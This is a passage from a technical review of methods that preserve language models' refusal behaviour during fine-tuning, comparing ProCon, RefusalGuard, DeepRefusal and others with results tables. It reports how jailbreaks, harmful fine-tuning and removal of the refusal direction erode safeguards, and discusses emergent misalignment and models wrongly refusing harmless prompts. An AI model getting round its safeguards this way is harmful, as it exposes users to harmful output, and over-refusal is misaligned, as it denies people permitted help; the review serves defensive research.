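In benign fine-tuning, none of the penalised tokens belongs to an answer to a harmful request. The penalty can still help, again because the weights are shared. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to a weight matrix that writes into the residual stream, the layer's output for an input x moves along the refusal direction by

r̂ᵀ ΔW x

ProCon pushes this number towards zero for the training inputs. If harmful prompts produce inputs that are roughly combinations of the training inputs, the number will be small for them too.

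The protection fails when harmful prompts use input directions that are missing from the training data. Suppose r̂ᵀΔW = (0.3, 0). A harmless training input of (0, 2) gives 0.3×0 + 0×2 = 0, so there is no penalty. A harmful input of (−3, 1) gives 0.3×(−3) + 0×1 = −0.9, so its refusal signal falls, but the loss doesn't include this drop because the input isn't in the training data.

Du and colleagues address this by adding 1,000 safety-oriented examples to the training data, so that the penalty covers both sides of the refusal direction. They support this with an argument from Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's outputs respond to a change in its parameters. In their formulation, the information along the refusal direction depends partly on how strongly the network's units respond at each projection onto that direction. They argue that data from only one side keeps this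 factor small, which weakens the constraint. They present the argument as inspiration for the method rather than a proof, and they don't measure the factor.

The added examples also contribute to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so they directly train the model to give safe answers. An improvement after adding them could come from this training, from better data for the penalty, or from both.

### Strong at first, then switched off

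A light penalty throughout training, with α at 0.1 or 0.2, preserved the gains on the reasoning task but protected refusal only moderately. Raising α to 1 or 2 protected refusal better but reduced those gains. Since most of the drift happens early, Du and colleagues concentrated the penalty at the start of training. In their warm-up version, they set α to 1 or 2 for the first few epochs, then removed the penalty and trained for the usual ten epochs.

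The two Llama models needed about four warm-up epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. Adding the safety examples halved these numbers. The researchers suspect that Qwen2 needed more because its original safety training was weaker, but they can't check this because its developers haven't published the details. Users therefore have to tune the warm-up length for each model. Without safety data, Qwen2 trains for 26 epochs instead of 10.

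The penalty worked better on all layers than on the last one alone. With a light constant penalty, Llama 2's attack success rate was 48.33% when the penalty covered only the last layer and 28.82% when it covered all of them. Qwen2's rate was 46.09% with the last layer and 36.27% with all layers. A constraint on the last layer may come too late because drift in one layer feeds into the next, though constraining every layer also restrains the model more overall.

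### Separating the penalty from the safety data

Du and colleagues tested each model on six sets of harmful prompts, 540 in total. Two sets of 110, from AdvBench and CatQA, contain plain requests. The other four use jailbreaks. SAP30 and a template that dictates the first words of the answer have 110 prompts each, and AutoDAN and PAIR, which generate a new disguise for each request, have 50 each. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5, and the averages weight all six sets equally. For Llama 2, the researchers fine-tuned with the penalty, with safety data, with both and with neither. They tried each combination in benign fine-tuning and again with 100 compliant answers to harmful requests mixed in.

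| Llama 2 7B | ASR, benign | Score, benign | ASR, harmful | Score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.12% | 1.20 | 6.12% | 1.20 |
| Neither | 61.18% | 3.33 | 67.06% | 3.76 |
| Safety data only | 35.27% | 2.51 | 46.43% | 3.10 |
| Warm-up penalty only | 20.49% | 1.39 | 39.82% | 2.29 |
| Both | 12.88% | 1.44 | 15.21% | 1.61 |

The penalty did more to preserve refusal than the safety data in both settings, and it did not hurt performance on the reasoning task. Accuracy rose from 41.6% before benign fine-tuning to between 66.0% and 67.0% in all four runs.

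In benign fine-tuning, the two measures worked almost independently. Safety data alone multiplied the ASR by 0.58 and the penalty alone multiplied it by 0.33. If the effects were independent, both together would bring 61.18% down to 11.8%, and the observed figure was 12.88%. With harmful data, the same calculation predicts 27.6%, but the observed ASR was 15.21%, so there the two reinforced each other. This fits the researchers' idea that safety examples give the penalty more to work with, although one run per cell can't establish it. (Their text credits the warm-up penalty with an 11.09-point reduction under harmful fine-tuning, which is the figure for the light constant penalty. The reduction in their table is 27.24 points.)

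After benign fine-tuning, adding safety data to the penalty lowered ASR from 20.49% to 12.88%, but the average harmfulness score barely changed (1.39 without the safety data and 1.44 with it). Part of the reason may be that ASR is measured by phrase matching, which can count a refusal as a successful attack if it lacks the standard wording. On AdvBench, 13.64% of attacks on the penalty-only model counted as successes, but the average harmfulness score was only 1.14. It would have been at least 1.55 if all of those answers had been fully harmful, so most of them evidently were not. Part of the apparent benefit of the safety data may therefore be that the model phrases its refusals in the standard way.

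The two measures also helped with different attacks. Safety data alone lowered ASR on AdvBench from 30.91% to 4.55%, but on SAP30 only from 81.82% to 69.09%. The penalty alone lowered ASR on SAP30 to 7.27% and on AutoDAN from 70% to 8%. Neither alone did much against PAIR. ASR there was 68% after plain fine-tuning, 60% with safety data, 64% with the penalty and 48% with both, compared with 32% for the original model. These PAIR results are consistent with Chua and colleagues'.

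### Results on other models and against other methods

The most competitive baseline was SWAT, an earlier method by several of the same researchers. SWAT also has a warm-up stage, but works on the weights. It finds modules that can be trained with little damage to safety and shifts more of the early learning onto them. The table gives the average ASR after benign fine-tuning.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
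|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.12% | 5.73% | 18.91% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.18% | 71.30% | 69.09% |
| SWAT | 27.82% | 31.37% | 55.87% |
| Light constant penalty | 28.82% | 62.70% | 36.27% |
| Warm-up penalty | 20.49% | 37.88% | 33.52% |
| SWAT with safety data | 24.82% | 11.03% | 20.91% |
| Light constant penalty with safety data | 17.00% | 12.49% | 21.15% |
| Warm-up penalty with safety data | 12.88% | 9.15% | 17.58% |

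On Llama 3, the penalty without safety data lost to SWAT. It did better on plain requests, with 13.64% on AdvBench against SWAT's 37.27%, but much worse on AutoDAN (66% against 34%) and PAIR (74% against 46%). The light constant penalty hardly helped this model at all. On Qwen2 the order was reversed, and the warm-up penalty beat SWAT by 22 points. (The text gives this lead as 35.57 points, which is the improvement over plain fine-tuning.)

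With safety data, ProCon had the lowest ASR on all three models, but the margins were small. On Llama 3 it beat SWAT by 1.88 points, and almost all of that lead came from AutoDAN, where seven fewer of the 50 attacks succeeded. Du and colleagues left out the run with safety data alone for Llama 3 and Qwen2, so we can't tell how much of Llama 3's fall to 9.15% came from the penalty. Adding the data cut ASR under the light constant penalty from 62.70% to 12.49%, so the data may account for most of the reduction.

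The remaining baselines, tested only on Llama 2, were weaker in benign fine-tuning. Safe LoRA, which projects the weight change onto a safety-related subspace, reached 42.64% and lowered task accuracy to 57.2%. Two versions of Resta, which adds a safety vector to the weights after fine-tuning, reached about 49%. SPPFT, which freezes the layers most important for safety, reached 47.42% with a task accuracy of 59.6%. When the training data included harmful examples, SPPFT reached 76.21%, higher than plain fine-tuning, while Safe LoRA reached 38.70%, slightly below the 39.82% for the warm-up penalty alone. ProCon still had a better harmfulness score in that comparison, 2.29 against Safe LoRA's 2.75.

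Du and colleagues repeated the benign experiment with GSM8K as the training data. The full method lowered Llama 2's ASR from 51.40% to 9.46%, with a task accuracy of 32.0%, compared with 32.2% for plain fine-tuning. SWAT with safety data reached an ASR of 13.82%.

### Is drift the cause?

Du and colleagues recomputed the directions after training with ProCon and found cosines closer to 1, particularly in the deeper layers. The warm-up and the safety data each reduced drift further, and the version with both had the least drift and the lowest ASR. The researchers conclude that drift is one of the main causes of lost refusal.

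The experiments show that the penalty reduces both drift and ASR, but not that it reduces ASR by reducing drift. Any restriction on training may keep a model closer to its original behaviour and reduce drift as a by-product. Du and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which is to apply the same penalty along a random direction or one that carries a different concept. SPPFT, which freezes whole layers, lowered accuracy more than ProCon did and protected refusal less. This suggests that restricting training in general isn't enough, but SPPFT differs from ProCon in too many ways to replace the missing control.

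The direction itself can also turn, because the penalty only limits how far the coordinates of training examples move along the old direction. In the running example, suppose that fine-tuning leaves the harmless mean at (3, −1) but moves the harmful mean from (6, 3) to (10, 0), at right angles to the old direction. The harmful mean's projection is still 6, so a penalty on changes to that projection would be zero. But the new difference is (7, 1), and its cosine with the old one is 25 / (5 × 7.07), or 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. The measured cosines nevertheless rose under ProCon in these models, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

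Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested more directly whether a stable direction goes with stable refusal, though without using ProCon. They added the same 500 examples to each task's training data: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. In the exposure condition, the model trained on those answers. In the distillation condition, it learned to match the original model's output scores on the same examples. Another condition combined the two. The table shows the results after three tasks. ASR is the share of HarmBench requests for which a classifier judged the model's answer harmful. The last column is the share of Llama's refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed its current refusal direction.

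| Training | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, ASR | Llama, cosine | Llama, ASR | Llama refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Exposure | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Exposure and distillation | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

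In Mistral, task-only training and exposure turned the direction by nearly the same amount, but one model gave harmful answers to 69.6% of requests and the other to 1.0%. A large turn can therefore accompany either a loss or a gain of refusal. In Llama, the model whose direction moved furthest had the lowest ASR and hardly used that direction any more. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that preserving the original direction is not a reliable proxy for safety. They caution that Llama's refusal may have moved to another layer or direction rather than spread over several, because they examined one layer per model and removed the direction on only 60 prompts.

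These results show that drift alone isn't enough to make a model lose refusal, but they don't contradict Du and colleagues' narrower claim about ordinary fine-tuning. Exposure trains new refusals, which can make up for any refusals lost to drift. In the runs without exposure, the model with the higher cosine also had the lower ASR, for both Mistral and Llama. But even that comparison can't isolate the direction's effect, because distillation keeps the model's whole output distribution near the original.

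A constraint that preserves a model's refusals also preserves its failures to refuse. The original Mistral model gave harmful answers to 52.1% of the requests, and distillation kept it near that level. Exposure resulted in a low ASR, but Mistral then refused 66.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests on one benchmark, up from 13.0%. Du and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear whether ProCon with safety data also makes models refuse more harmless requests.

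Evidence from other models is consistent with this. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared publicly released fine-tuned models with the aligned models they came from. The cosine between the two refusal directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for models derived from Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.71 to 0.98 for those derived from Qwen3-1.7B. This cosine was only weakly associated with how much the models had deteriorated. Sushi-Coder, a coding model, kept a cosine near 1 but lost 13 points on the safety tests. The weak association is weaker evidence against the drift account than it would be if deterioration were measured by safety alone. The measure used averages safety with cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general knowledge, so a model that had only forgotten facts would count as deteriorated.

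*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) gives clearer evidence that directions with nearly the same angle can differ in how much refusal depends on them. The study follows OLMo, an open model family, through the stages of its original training. From the supervised fine-tuning stage onwards, the refusal directions stayed closely aligned with the final one, and the models refused nearly all of 60 AdvBench prompts. Yet removing the direction reduced refusal much less at the supervised stage than at later stages. To find out whether a constraint has preserved the mechanism, researchers would therefore need to remove the direction after fine-tuning and measure how much refusal falls. Du and colleagues did not do this. *RefusalGuard* does at least track harmful prompts' projections as well as the rotation, so it can detect a shrinking signal that the cosine misses.

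### Why refusal survives when the penalty is gone

Refusal does not fully collapse when the penalty ends, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the penalty continuously holding activations in place. After four epochs with the penalty and ten without it, Llama 2 had an ASR of 20.49%, lower than the 28.82% it had under a light penalty applied throughout. Du and colleagues also tried keeping a very light penalty (α of 0.001 or 0.01) after the warm-up. Across the three models, the change in ASR ranged from a 3.2-point fall to a 2.7-point rise, which they considered too inconsistent to justify the extra computation.

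Their explanation is that the warm-up carries the model past the early phase of large updates. They also report that the warm-up improves task performance only a little, so the model must learn most of the reasoning task after the penalty is removed. This implies that the model can learn the task without giving up refusal. Since the loss on benign data has no term for refusal, whether the finished model still refuses seems to depend on its starting point, and a short constraint can have a lasting effect by changing that starting point.

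It is unclear whether the warm-up has to involve the refusal direction. SWAT restricts early training without using any refusal direction, and on Llama 3 it protected refusal better than the ProCon warm-up did. Both methods may work mainly by letting the model learn the style and format of the new data gently. Testing a warm-up with a lower learning rate, or with the penalty on an unrelated direction, would help settle this. Du and colleagues have ruled out only the simplest alternative, that the extra epochs explain the benefit. Safety got worse when they trained for as many epochs without the penalty.

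The remaining protection is also partial. After the warm-up version, Llama 2's ASR was still more than three times its original level, and Llama 3's was more than six times. The unconstrained epochs also used the same data as the warm-up, on which the loss had already begun to fall. A new dataset would raise the loss again and cause large updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the order of tasks matters a great deal in unprotected models. Science questions raised Llama's ASR from 5.8% to only 10.4% when they came first, but the models that trained on them last ended at 47.7% on average. Someone who fine-tunes a ProCon model again would probably have to repeat the warm-up, but Du and colleagues tested only one round of fine-tuning.

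## What do other activation constraints protect?

ProCon keeps one coordinate of each activation near its original value and doesn't constrain the others. Other methods constrain more of the activation, or change activations during training to reduce unwanted changes to the weights.

### Holding the whole activation in place

The simplest constraint penalises any movement at all. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, developed one for image models, which often lose the ability to recognise other things when someone fine-tunes them on, say, satellite photographs. Their method, LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

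L = L_CE + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ_t(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

Here Φ(x) joins the activations from several layers into one vector. The subscript 0 marks the original model and t the current one. The sum runs over the N training images. Preserving only the last layer's activations did not work well. LDIFS penalises the earlier move from (2, 1) to (6, −2) by 4² + 3² = 25, while ProCon adds no penalty for it.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared LDIFS with L2SP, an older penalty on the distance between the weights:

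L = L_CE + λ · ‖θ_t − θ₀‖²

They argue that distance between weights is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since two very different sets of weights can compute nearly the same outputs. To measure forgetting, they trained simple classifiers on the features of CLIP, an image model, before and after fine-tuning. After plain fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, accuracy on eight other datasets fell by 8.73 points on average. It fell by 2.11 points with L2SP and by 0.29 with LDIFS. Accuracy on the house numbers was between 96.5% and 97.5% in all three cases. In a run on satellite images, LDIFS models were further from their original weights than L2SP models but closer to their original activations.

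The penalty used only the fine-tuning images, yet features for other datasets also stayed stable. This is encouraging for protecting refusal without harmful prompts, but image classifiers have nothing like refusal, so the result can't show that refusal would survive.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, adapted LDIFS to language models by comparing the residual stream at every fifth layer and every token. Such a broad penalty probably also hinders useful learning. They found this problem with a related constraint, a KL penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities near the original ones, which did poorly on a synthetic arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's. LDIFS constrains activations rather than outputs, so it may hinder learning to a different degree, but it too penalises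 changes whether they come from losing a refusal or learning a new skill.

### Measuring damage to a refusal subspace

*RefusalGuard*, by Sadia Asif and Mohammad Mohammadi Amiri, falls between LDIFS and ProCon. It protects a few directions at each chosen layer, taken from a refusal cone like those of Wollschläger and colleagues. The directions are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that form the columns of a matrix B₀. The vector z = B₀ᵀh contains the projections of an activation h onto these directions.

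Before constraining anything, Asif and Amiri measured what fine-tuning does to this subspace. The length of z on harmful prompts gives the strength of the refusal signal. They also compute the cosine between h and the part of h inside the subspace, which works out as ‖z‖ / ‖h‖ and which they call alignment. To measure drift, they extract a new cone B_t from the fine-tuned model and calculate

Drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀB_t‖_* / k

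where k is the number of directions and ‖·‖_* adds up the matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. With a single direction, drift is 1 − |cos θ|. The direction that turned from (3, 4) to (3, 1) in the earlier example would score 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

A cone can also become lopsided without turning. Asif and Amiri therefore convert the projections into shares, pⱼ = |zⱼ| / Σ|zᵢ|, and calculate their entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. Four equal shares give the maximum of 1.386, and the entropy falls as one direction comes to dominate. The last measure, interference, is the fraction of a training step's effect on a harmful prompt's activation that lies inside the subspace:

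Interference = ‖B₀B₀ᵀΔh‖ / ‖Δh‖

When LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned without a constraint, alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and the refusal signal lost 32% of its strength. Drift rose from 0 to 0.31, interference from 0.12 to 0.46, and ASR from 7% to 41%. Of the five layers measured, layer 16 had the most drift and interference, and the damage was smaller at layers 8 and 24.

The starting alignment of 0.91 is surprisingly high, because it means that 83% (0.91²) of the activation's squared length lies in a handful of directions, out of 4,096 in this model. If the figure is right, the subspace probably contains much that is unrelated to refusal, and holding it fixed would constrain more than the method's name suggests.

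### Penalising edits inside the subspace

RefusalGuard leaves the model's own weights frozen. It trains small modules that edit activations as they pass through chosen layers, a technique called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). Each edit has the form

h̃ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R and W are thin matrices and b is a short vector, all learned. Rh reads a few coordinates of the activation, Wh + b supplies new values for them, and Rᵀ writes the difference back. For example, suppose R = (1, 0), so that it reads the first coordinate, and the activation is (2, 1). If Wh + b comes to 5, the edit is (3, 0) and the new activation is (5, 1).

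Nothing in this formula keeps edits out of the refusal subspace, so Asif and Amiri add a penalty on the part of each edit inside it. With P = B₀B₀ᵀ, which projects a vector onto the subspace, the full loss is

L = L_task + λ · Σ over layers, average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

with the average taken over the training examples and the edited tokens.

Suppose a three-dimensional activation has two refusal directions, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and an edit of (3, −1, 0.5). The edit's projections on the two directions are 0.6×3 − 0.8×1 = 1 and 0.5. The part inside the subspace is 1×(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5×(0, 0, 1) = (0.6, 0.8, 0.5), and the penalty is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The remainder, (2.4, −1.8, 0), has a squared length of 9 and adds no penalty. LDIFS would penalise the edit's full squared length of 10.25.

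The low-rank form has an advantage when the training data contains no harmful prompts, because every edit is a combination of the rows of R, whatever the input. If training makes those rows perpendicular to the refusal subspace, no prompt can cause an edit that changes the activations within that subspace. Otherwise, the penalty has the same weakness as ProCon on prompts unlike the training data.

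The penalty also can't detect every loss of refusal, because it compares the activation just before an edit with the activation just after it, not with the original model's activation. In an earlier example, refusal lay along the second axis and a layer added the first coordinate to the second. An edit from (2, 3) to (0, 3) carries no penalty there, but it lowers the refusal projection at the next layer from 5 to 3. The next layer's penalty doesn't include this drop because it covers only that layer's own edit. ProCon would detect the drop if it occurred on a training token.

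### Ten harmful examples

In their main test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned five aligned models on ten synthetic harmful examples. They compared RefusalGuard with LoRA and with two methods designed to disrupt or separate harmful activations, Circuit Breakers and RepBend. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, with safety measured on AdvBench.

| Method | ASR | Average harmfulness score | Answers rated at or near maximum harm | GSM8K accuracy |
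|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 3.78 | 67% | 76.0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 23.0% | 2.60 | 34% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 2.15 | 28% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.85% | 1.85 | 21% | 67.0% |

By ASR, RefusalGuard prevented nearly all the damage, but the fourth column is hard to reconcile with this. The paper defines that column as the share of answers that receive the maximum or near-maximum harmfulness rating. An average rating of 1.85 is consistent with roughly 21% of answers scoring 5 and nearly all the rest scoring 1. Yet the same row in the paper reports a refusal rate of 99.15%, and a refusal shouldn't receive the highest harm rating. The judge may have rated the request rather than the answer, or the two measures may come from different judgements. If the harm ratings are accurate, RefusalGuard's lead over RepBend is only 7 percentage points (21% against 28%), and its protection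 is far from complete.

Other reported values conflict with their definitions. Exact match is supposed to be stricter than accuracy, but on GSM8K it is higher for every method. After unconstrained training, the largest of the four cone shares averages 0.53, so the average entropy can be at most about 1.21, but the paper reports 1.25. These discrepancies don't overturn the ranking of the methods, but they are a reason to replicate the results independently before relying on the exact numbers.

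The nine-point gap in mathematics between LoRA and RefusalGuard is odd as well. Asif and Amiri attribute the loss of utility to the restriction on refusal-related directions. But the training data was ten harmful examples, so there was no mathematics to learn, and a penalty that limits edits should tend to keep the model near its original ability. The edits themselves may cause some of the loss. The comparison doesn't include a score for the model before fine-tuning, so it's also unclear how much of the gap is a loss.

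### How much does the penalty add?

In the main comparison, RefusalGuard differs from LoRA both in editing activations instead of weights and in using a penalty. To separate these effects, Asif and Amiri trained the same editing modules on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with different values of the penalty weight λ. At λ = 0, the method is ordinary ReFT.

| Penalty weight λ | Alignment | Cone drift | ASR | Utility score |
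|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 17% | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 9% | 0.764 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

This is the paper's best evidence that the penalty matters. Freezing the weights and editing activations didn't protect refusal by itself, since ASR still rose from 7% to 41%. A penalty weight of 0.1 prevented most of that rise and lowered utility by only 0.009, and a penalty weight of 0.5 kept ASR at its original level. Asif and Amiri don't say which training data they used for this test, so the results can't be compared directly with those from the ten-example test.

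As with ProCon, there is no control that applies an equally strong penalty to a random subspace. This control would be particularly useful here because the refusal subspace seems to contain so much of each activation. A random subspace with the same number of dimensions would contain almost none, so a fair control would need to match the refusal subspace in both number of dimensions and share of each activation.

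The benign runs are closer to ordinary use. The table compares the two methods on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on mathematics, medical questions (MedQA) and general instructions (OpenOrca). Accuracy is measured on the task used for training.

| Training data | AdvBench ASR, LoRA | AdvBench ASR, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
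| MedQA | 35% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 37% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard reduced ASR by a similar amount in all three domains and lowered accuracy by about two points. None of these runs used the editing modules without the penalty, so they don't show how much of the benefit in benign training comes from the penalty. ASR with RefusalGuard was also higher after training on any of these datasets than after training on the ten harmful examples. This may be because the benign datasets required more training steps, in which case the ten examples are not the hardest test for RefusalGuard.

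### Removing a direction while the model trains

A penalty allows some movement if the task gain is large enough. Concept ablation fine-tuning is stricter because it removes a chosen direction from the residual stream during fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) credits the method to Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who applied it to directions they had labelled with a concept.

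Removing a direction from an activation also removes the training signal along that direction. Suppose the direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the loss would push the activation by (1, 2). The projection of this push onto r̂ is 0.6×1 + 0.8×2 = 2.2, and subtracting 2.2×(0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to r̂. Training therefore can't lower the loss by changing how much the model uses the direction's concept at that point.

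Unlike ProCon, ablation doesn't keep the concept fixed. Training doesn't reward changes along the ablated direction, but it also doesn't correct any that other weight updates cause. This is a weakness for refusal, which researchers want to keep. It may not matter much for an unwanted concept, since the aim there is to stop the model from learning to rely on it.

Ablation can also remove information that the task needs. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* tries to avoid this by changing the weight gradients instead of the activations, so the concept stays available to the model. It finds the direction from the LoRA weight update, so nobody has to label the concept first.

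Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, remove the refusal direction for a different purpose. Their method, DeepRefusal, is a form of safety training that teaches a model to refuse even when its usual refusal signal is missing. During training, they subtract the direction from activations at random layers and tokens:

h′ = h − Q · M · (r̂·h) r̂

Q is 1 with probability p for each layer, and M is 1 with probability p for each token in that layer; otherwise they are 0. At p = 0.5, the method removes the direction from about a quarter of the activations. The training targets for harmful requests are refusals, so the model must find another way to refuse. Some of these examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must switch to refusing.

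The effect of random removal is clearest when the rest of the training stays the same. The next table gives results for Llama3-8B-instruct. The middle columns show ASR under CodeAttack and under an attack that removes the trained model's own refusal direction. The last column shows the share of 200 harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused.

| Removal probability p | ASR, CodeAttack | ASR, direction removed | Harmless prompts refused |
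|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the model nearly stops depending on the direction for refusal. However, it refuses more harmless prompts, and at p = 1 it refuses almost half of them. The protection also varies by model. Removing the direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time against the trained Llama2-7B, and CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time against Mistral-7B.

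Xie and colleagues computed the refusal direction once, before training. They also tried updating it as the model changed, but the new estimates were unstable, and adding or removing them often failed to control refusal. On Llama3, the direction-removal attack succeeded 75.8% of the time with updated directions, compared with 0.2% with the fixed direction. Updating the direction may be a particular problem for DeepRefusal, because its training is meant to stop the model from relying on the direction being re-estimated. The result still supports using a fixed reference, as ProCon and RefusalGuard do.

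Xie and colleagues say that protecting a model from later fine-tuning is outside DeepRefusal's scope. Refusal might be harder to remove by fine-tuning if it no longer depends on one direction. But constraining that direction later would also protect less, because most of the refusal would come from elsewhere. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw something similar when refusal examples left Llama hardly dependent on the direction they measured.

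### Adding the unwanted direction

Unlike most activation constraints, preventative steering pushes the model towards the trait that researchers want it to avoid, usually a persona such as an "evil" assistant. Kaczér and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain, such as code with hidden vulnerabilities, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

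To find a persona vector, they give a model the same questions with an "evil" system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and with a "helpful" one. A language model checks that the answers show the intended trait. The vector e is then the difference between the mean activations over the two sets of answers, and during fine-tuning they add it at a chosen layer:

h̃ = h + α · e

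According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the vector means the model doesn't need to shift along that direction to fit the data. Suppose the training answers fit best when the projection on e is 3, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the projection reaches 3. If steering adds the 3 instead, the weights don't need to change the projection, and it returns to 0 when the steering stops.

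The same arithmetic implies that steering away from the trait would backfire. If researchers subtract 2 during training, the weights must supply 5 to reach the same point, and the finished model is left at 5. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a result from another paper that fits this account. Steering a model away from a persona direction during full fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while adding a random vector of the same length lowered it. The result needs repeating because it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained once per condition on medical data. Still, it is a reason not to assume that pushing activations in the safe direction during training makes the finished model safer.

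Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering was excellent at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, and the answers stayed coherent. It worked much less well in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. There, adding the evil vector could stop the model from learning the task at all, probably because the steered model produces too few good answers to reward. The method also made it harder to teach narrow bad behaviour on purpose, which some researchers need to do for testing.

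For refusal, the equivalent would be to subtract the refusal direction during fine-tuning, so that steering already supplies any shift towards compliance that training would otherwise build into the weights. Kaczér and colleagues steered with a persona direction, so their results don't show whether this would work. It would also require guessing in advance how strongly fine-tuning will push towards compliance. If the steering strength α is too small, the weights still learn part of the shift, and if it is too large, they learn to overcompensate, which could make the model refuse harmless requests.

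### Moving activations on purpose

Not every movement along the refusal direction is damage. A model that refuses too many harmless questions needs some of its activations to move away from refusal. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, train for this with a method called ACTOR. They use harmful prompts, ordinary harmless ones and "pseudo-harmful" ones, which sound dangerous but aren't. For a prompt with activation a, and a refusal direction R that keeps its original length, they first calculate

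Proj(a) = (R·a / ‖R‖²) R

The target activation is a − α · Proj(a) for both kinds of harmless prompt and a + α · Proj(a) for harmful prompts. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's activation and its target.

With R = (3, 4) and α = 0.5, a harmless activation of (2, 1) has a projection vector of (1.2, 1.6) and a target of (1.4, 0.2). Its coordinate along R halves from 2 to 1. A pseudo-harmful activation of (6, 3) has a target of (4.2, 0.6), and its coordinate halves from 6 to 3. The activation with the stronger refusal signal therefore moves three times as far. When Dabas and colleagues tried moving every activation by the same amount, the model produced nonsense.

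They chose this scaling after finding the smallest shift that made the model answer each wrongly refused prompt. The required shift grew with the projection, with a correlation of 0.63. They call this a strong linear relationship, but it accounts for only about 40% of the variation, so the scaling is useful but only approximates the shift a particular prompt needs.

ACTOR trains only one layer and needs no target answers. Unlike Xie and colleagues, Dabas and colleagues recompute the direction at intervals during training, and they report stable results. The difference may arise because ACTOR keeps using the direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts, whereas DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse without it.

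| Model | Harmless prompts answered, before | After | AdvBench prompts refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 61.5% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 60.5% | 84.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 71.8% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The first pair of columns averages five tests of wrongful refusal. In both Llama models, the training greatly reduced wrongful refusals and hardly changed the response to plainly harmful requests. A ProCon penalty on the same pseudo-harmful prompts would have resisted this improvement. Anyone who fine-tunes a model partly to make it less cautious would therefore need to limit the penalty to harmful prompts or set new target values for the harmless ones. However, Dabas and colleagues measured safety only on AdvBench's direct requests. Jailbreaks often disguise a harmful request as a harmless one, so lowering the refusal signal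 on prompts that merely sound dangerous could make some jailbreaks more effective.

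## What do weight constraints protect, and what do they miss?

Weight constraints limit the fine-tuning update ΔW itself. Some guarantee that a layer's output on certain prompts will not change however long training lasts, which no penalty on activations can guarantee. The hard part is working out which weight changes would damage refusal. Researchers have tried freezing the weights that matter most, keeping the update close to the one that alignment training made, and removing the part of the update that acts on harmful prompts.

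### Freezing the important weights

The simplest constraint leaves some weights out of training. If S is the set of layers that matter most for safety, then

ΔW_ℓ = 0 for every layer ℓ in S

and the other layers train as usual. SPPFT, one of the baselines in Du and colleagues' experiments, works in this way. There it gave only modest protection in benign fine-tuning, and with harmful examples in the data it did worse than plain fine-tuning.

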